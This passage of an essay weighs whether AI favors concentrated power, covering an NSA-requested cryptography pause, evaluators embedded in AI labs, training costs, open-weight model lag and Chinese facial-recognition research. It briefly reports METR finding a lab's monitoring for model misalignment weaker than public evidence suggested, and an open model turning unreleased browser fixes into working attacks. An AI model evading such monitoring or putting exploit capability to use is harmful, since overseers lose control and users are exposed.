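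The first serious test came in the autumn of 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped such research at the NSA's request. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all three had complied.

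According to the same two people, the NSA is considering one rule that would require staff at AI companies to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and another that would let the agency see significant findings first. Governments usually require clearances for work on government secrets, and have seldom used them to restrict theoretical science. Some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own results, much as the "born secret" rule can classify a private citizen's ideas about bombs.

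This does support the fourth premise. The people affected don't handle weapons or necessarily model weights, and no law, public rule or court approval backed the request. But code-breaking is the NSA's job, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role by calling encryption "a little bit of special case". In the early 1980s the agency also persuaded some academic cryptographers to submit papers for voluntary review, an arrangement that faded as the field grew. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export of encryption software and largely gave up. This time the public learned of the pause within about two months, whereas scientific advice against the hydrogen bomb stayed secret for 25 years.

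Two companies found these weaknesses independently, so secrecy is unlikely to contain them for long. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

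Replacing the weak encryption would also do the job. New standards that rest on different mathematics already exist, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027. Once everybody has switched, a stolen attack will be of little use except against messages recorded earlier. Secrecy gives people time to switch, so it needs to last only until they have. If the restrictions last longer than that, they will be much stronger evidence for the fourth premise than the pause is.

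### Objections to security rule

Critics of the June directive focused on how the government acted. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", with even less process. The article also says that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. If the export controls partly continued that dispute, officials were using security powers against a critic, as the union accused Kerr-McGee of doing with its lie detectors. The government says it was responding to a flaw in the safeguards, and both explanations could be true.

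Lawyers questioned the directive's legal basis. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analyzed it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed to an exception in the export rules for software already in wide circulation, which reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The digital rights group EFF compared the controls with those of the 1990s, when its lawsuits helped establish that computer code is a form of speech. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is open, fair and based on technical facts.

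Vetting is a weaker objection than it looks for citizens, since around four million Americans already hold security clearances and clearing 10,000 laboratory workers would add about a quarter of one percent. Foreigners are a harder problem because governments rarely clear them and American AI companies depend on them. The Manhattan Project could hardly have managed without its foreign scientists, and Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in 1942. A rule that drove such people abroad would give a rival their knowledge without the rival having to steal it.

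### Inspectors inside the laboratories

A guarded AI laboratory becomes part of a security state only if outsiders cannot check the people guarding it. Two companies have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

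METR, an outside reviewer, has already used a company's secret material to publish criticism the company might have preferred to avoid, without revealing the secrets. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the danger of catastrophe from the company's own models misbehaving was low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and nonpublic examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

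Evaluators do not stop thieves, and every additional person with access is another possible leak. They also depend on the companies' consent. METR works by agreement, whereas bank examiners work for the government and can demand documents by law. Still, evaluators show that strict protection of dangerous material can coexist with outside scrutiny, which Ayres did not expect. Regulation could go further by following the NRC, the American reactor regulator, which publishes each year how many mock attacks the guards failed to stop but keeps the attackers' methods secret. A regulator could hire specialists to try to copy AI laboratories' weights and publish similar figures.

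## Whether AI favors concentrated power

AI might concentrate power even if nobody steals a model, because it suits large organizations better than small ones. George Orwell similarly argued in 1945 that tanks lend themselves to despotism because they are complex and expensive, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, applied this contrast to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

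When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, thought it favored concentrated power, as tanks do, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build such a system. By August 2025 he was less sure. In his worst case, a handful of companies would control the models everybody uses, and could shape what people learn, record what they ask, and refuse to serve people whom officials dislike.

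He did not think the outcome was fixed. Broadcast television suits a despot, but democracies limited the danger for decades with rules on independence and competition. Soviet dissidents copied forbidden texts on photocopiers, yet a manufacturer can make a copier leave marks that identify the machine. He proposed watching whether training stays huge and costly, whether people can run good models on their own machines, and whether open models stay healthy.

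### The cost of training and the price of use

Stanley's examples of "big science" included the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, very roughly $35 billion in today's money. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion before it opens. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion and about 90 times what it spent in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers rather than training models, but no university or town could spend nearly that much.

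Whole countries struggle to keep up too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Using a model, by contrast, has become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

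*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices across the market roughly halved each year after adjusting for quality. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through more text before they answer. The lowest price for last year's ability is therefore a poor guide to what people pay for this year's.

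Low prices also spread the benefits of AI more reliably than they spread control over it. Samuel Insull cut the price of electricity for Chicago's households while buying up his rivals. The economist Tabarrok (2026) even argues, in the blog post *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that falling prices weaken the challenge from open models, because the leading companies' models become cheaper as well as better. Judged by the cost of building frontier models, AI looks more like a tank than it did when Stanley wrote.

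### How far open models lag

Open-weight models are evidence against the claim that AI favors concentrated power, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the maker's permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* separately measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability.

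| What the comparison covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |

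Comparing AI to a tank works poorly if everybody can own the same AI three to seven months later. The lag may also be shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held for a year, it would grow to about 8.4 times its starting value for open models and 4.5 times for closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in this result, but AISI's figures on hacking also suggest that the lag is shrinking. However, Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

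Models that people can run at home are less capable than the leading ones. According to Mozilla, on a general index in the summer of 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor matched the best models of a year earlier or less. Someone content with last year's AI can therefore avoid the gatekeepers Stanley feared.

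A person who runs an open-weight model still depends on whoever trained it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with its full data recipe, so users cannot check what shaped the models' answers. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. But in February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the result, which it could not have done with another company's closed model.

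Open models also depend on companies continuing to give away expensive work and on governments allowing it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats their future as depending more on economics than on ability. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The pressure could return because open models, like muskets, spread danger along with power, and that will probably be the reason if governments ever restrict them. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned Firefox fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

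### Present owners and the technology itself

Jürgen Geuter, a German technology writer who publishes as "tante", makes a much stronger claim than Stanley. According to flyingpenguin's critical reply, *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*, he argues that AI is inherently fascist and, like the atom bomb, demands a particular order. Geuter borrows the British management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He then infers AI's purpose from its uses and backers: Palantir's military software, investors who want no regulation, and image generators that reproduce the racism of their training data.

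flyingpenguin replies with Beer's own work. In the early 1970s Beer designed Cybersyn, a central computer system for running the nationalized economy of Salvador Allende's Chile. If a system is what it does, Cybersyn was socialist because it served a socialist government, and its politics came from the people in charge. By the same reasoning, the politics of AI lies in who owns and operates it. The examples offered are Apertus, which two Swiss public universities trained from scratch, and the models of the company Pleias. A person can run such a model on a private computer with no connection to its maker.

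This is a good answer to the requirement claim. Who owns a technology now cannot show that it is inherently political, because the question is whether it would work under other owners, and Apertus does. The answer is weaker against the compatibility claim, since neither model is near the frontier. flyingpenguin also mentions the Davy Crockett, a small American nuclear weapon of the 1960s. A three-man crew could fire it, but every warhead still came from a vast state industry. Frontier models are similar. A downloaded model keeps working without the laboratory that made it, but it soon goes out of date, and anyone who wants a current one depends on the large producers again.

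McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, makes an argument close to Geuter's by defining AI as "a layered arrangement of technologies, institutions, and ideologies" that appeals directly to the state. On that definition, Apertus hardly counts as a counterexample, because a different institution makes it a different thing. But if AI includes its current owners, the claim that it favors them is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

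Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, relies on Winner's weaker version in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He thinks AI could corrode democracy even if it works as intended, and compares it with the tomato harvester, which drove out small growers although nobody designed it to. He thinks companies buy AI mainly to replace workers, and that citizens who lose their economic importance will lose their political importance too.

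Timothy Mitchell's history of coal gives this some support, since miners won concessions partly because they could stop the supply. The workforce behind AI is already small. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee. But retired people vote in large numbers even though they cannot strike. Butterick's forecast also depends on AI replacing most workers and on governments failing to tax the companies that profit.

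### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful evidence on AI and authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Chinese police use surveillance cameras and facial recognition. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

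Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, since booming districts might have had both more protests and more money. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious link to police budgets, and found similar results.

Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could not show whether the purchases worked. The researchers instead looked at times when the weather favored protest, and found less unrest in prefectures whose police had accumulated more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that general modernization was not the cause.

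The purchases also helped the sellers. Two years after its first police contract in a restive area, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, including products for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Control and innovation therefore reinforced each other, and the title "AI-tocracy" refers to this relationship.

Police agencies that bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff and shifted toward desk jobs. Mumford thought automation solved the problem ancient rulers had with disobedient soldiers and workers. The change in police hiring is a small, measured step in that direction, since a government that needs fewer police has fewer people who might refuse its orders.

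One weakness is that the unrest data come from news reports. If the same police became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall by more than real unrest. The larger limit is that every prefecture had the same government, so comparing them is a good way to test whether the technology helps police who already want to suppress protest, but it cannot show whether AI would make a democracy less free. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. They also note that democracies can have a similar partnership with innovators, as when the American military's research agency paid for work that led to the internet. Facial recognition is also a different technology from language models, which both citizens and police can use.

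In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest at home. This extends the first half of the argument, that such governments want the technology, beyond China, but governments that buy it during unrest may have been planning a crackdown anyway. In 2019, however, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found AI surveillance in a larger share of liberal democracies (51 percent) than of closed autocracies (37 percent). Rich countries can afford more of it, so having it is weak evidence that a government uses it to repress people.

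### Observations that would test the claim

A compatibility claim allows exceptions, so it can't be refuted by one cooperative that trains a good model or proved by one dictatorship with good surveillance cameras. The tests in the table therefore mostly concern trends and differences between countries. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but choosing them in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

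| What to measure | Counts for the claim that AI favors concentrated power | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight model on the index Raschka used, in December 2028 | More than a year | Less than six months |
| Whether a model that runs on one consumer graphics processor matches the score Claude Fable 5.2 had in December 2026 | Still none by December 2028 | One does by December 2027, as Epoch AI's one-year pattern implies |
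| Who has trained a model from scratch that is within six months of the frontier, by the end of 2028 | Only companies in the United States and China | Also a public body or cooperative, or a company elsewhere |
| Effect of police facial recognition on peaceful protest in democracies, using the Chinese study's method | Protest falls about as much as in China | No measurable fall |
| Workers' share of national income by 2030 | Falls more in countries that adopt AI fastest | Holds up equally well in those countries |

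The test of facial recognition in democracies is the most informative about politics because it compares regimes that use the same equipment. If courts and elections prevent the effect found in China, that effect is due more to the government than to the cameras. Researchers would have to choose cities that adopted the technology for reasons unrelated to protest, such as a national grant. Otherwise, they would measure only where police expected trouble.

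The first two rows miss models that are not publicly released. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score privately before they release a model, and since April 2026 some companies have limited their strongest models to selected users. Open models could then stay three months behind what the public can buy while falling years behind what a company or government uses. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check this by publishing the date on which an internal model first reached each score. If the gap between internal use and public release grew from months to more than a year, that would support the claim even if open models passed both tests.
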